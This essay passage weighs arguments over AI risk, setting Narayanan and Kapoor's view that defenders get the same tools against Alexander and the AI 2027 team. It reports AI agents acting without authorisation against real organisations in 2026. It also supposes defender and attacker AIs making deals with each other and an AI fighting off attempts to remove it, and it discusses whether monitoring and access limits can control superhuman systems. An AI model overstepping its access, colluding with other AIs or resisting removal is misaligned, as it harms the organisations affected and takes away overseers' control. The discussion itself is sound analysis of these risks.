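Sceptics are right to question the molecular machines and other inventions that predictions of catastrophe often involve, since these may be decades away. But serious harm does not require such inventions, or even intelligence. The virus that causes Covid has no intelligence and a genome of only about 30,000 letters, yet the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million extra deaths in its first two years. In February 2000 a 15-year-old Canadian knocked the websites of Yahoo, Amazon and eBay offline.

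Seizing a government doesn't require new technology either. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. The plotters used persuasion, secrecy and soldiers willing to obey them. Many plotters already held senior army positions, so these cases also support Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to be careful about what authority people give AI. Taking control of one country is also much easier than keeping control of the whole world, which would require an AI to defeat every later attempt to remove it.

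Ordinary acts can become dangerous when software performs them much faster and far more often. A fraudster who talks to five people a day and fools one in a hundred finds a victim about every three weeks. An equally persuasive program that holds 100,000 conversations a day would find 1,000 victims a day. A writer for the technology publisher O'Reilly thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor only touch on such risks of scale, and gives the example of hiring. When prejudiced employers turned down qualified women and minority applicants in the past, a human had to make each decision.

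Alexander and his colleagues similarly argue that AI as a whole would not be safe even if it were no smarter than the brightest humans, because there would be many copies working fast. In 2026, AI agents used ordinary methods to breach real organisations' systems. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

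### Whether defenders can keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer is that defenders get the same tools. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point to fuzzers, programs that feed software many odd inputs until something breaks. They point out that fuzzers have for years been far better at finding flaws than unaided people. Anyone can download fuzzers, including criminals, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders know their own systems and can test them before an attacker does. A fix can also protect everyone who uses the software.

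But people have to install the fix. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, two months after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a published fix into an attack, and a hospital needs 60 days to test and install that fix. The hospital is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the hospital is no faster, the exposure grows to 59 days. Writing the fix more quickly wouldn't help, because the delay comes afterwards.

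If organisations adopt new tools slowly, as the normal-technology thesis holds, they will adopt new defences slowly too, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case for optimism. They accept that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They want governments to fund AI-assisted testing of such systems and reward experts who report flaws.

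They prefer this to restricting access to powerful AI. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck and that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. Still, those few months could be valuable, since the hospital in the example needs only two.

In biology, an attacker also has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire skills that are hard to learn from text. Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen defences at those steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop many attacks before they start. Once a new disease is spreading, better AI helps defenders less, because a vaccine still needs months of testing, as Moderna's did.

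The argument that defenders get the same tools also assumes that the defenders' AIs are on their side. Alexander and his colleagues compare the problem to espionage. An intelligence agency with excellent computer security still checks whether its staff work for a foreign power. If the attackers' and defenders' AIs both had their own goals, they might make a deal with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access, which don't require anyone to trust the AI. In the joint statement, the *AI 2027* team accepts that such controls can help with weaker systems but expects them to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman, which nobody can test yet.

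Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers took this seriously enough to point some of the world's best telescopes at the asteroid, and later observations ruled the impact out. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on AI risks too, so the remaining disagreement is about how much to restrict AI before that research is done.
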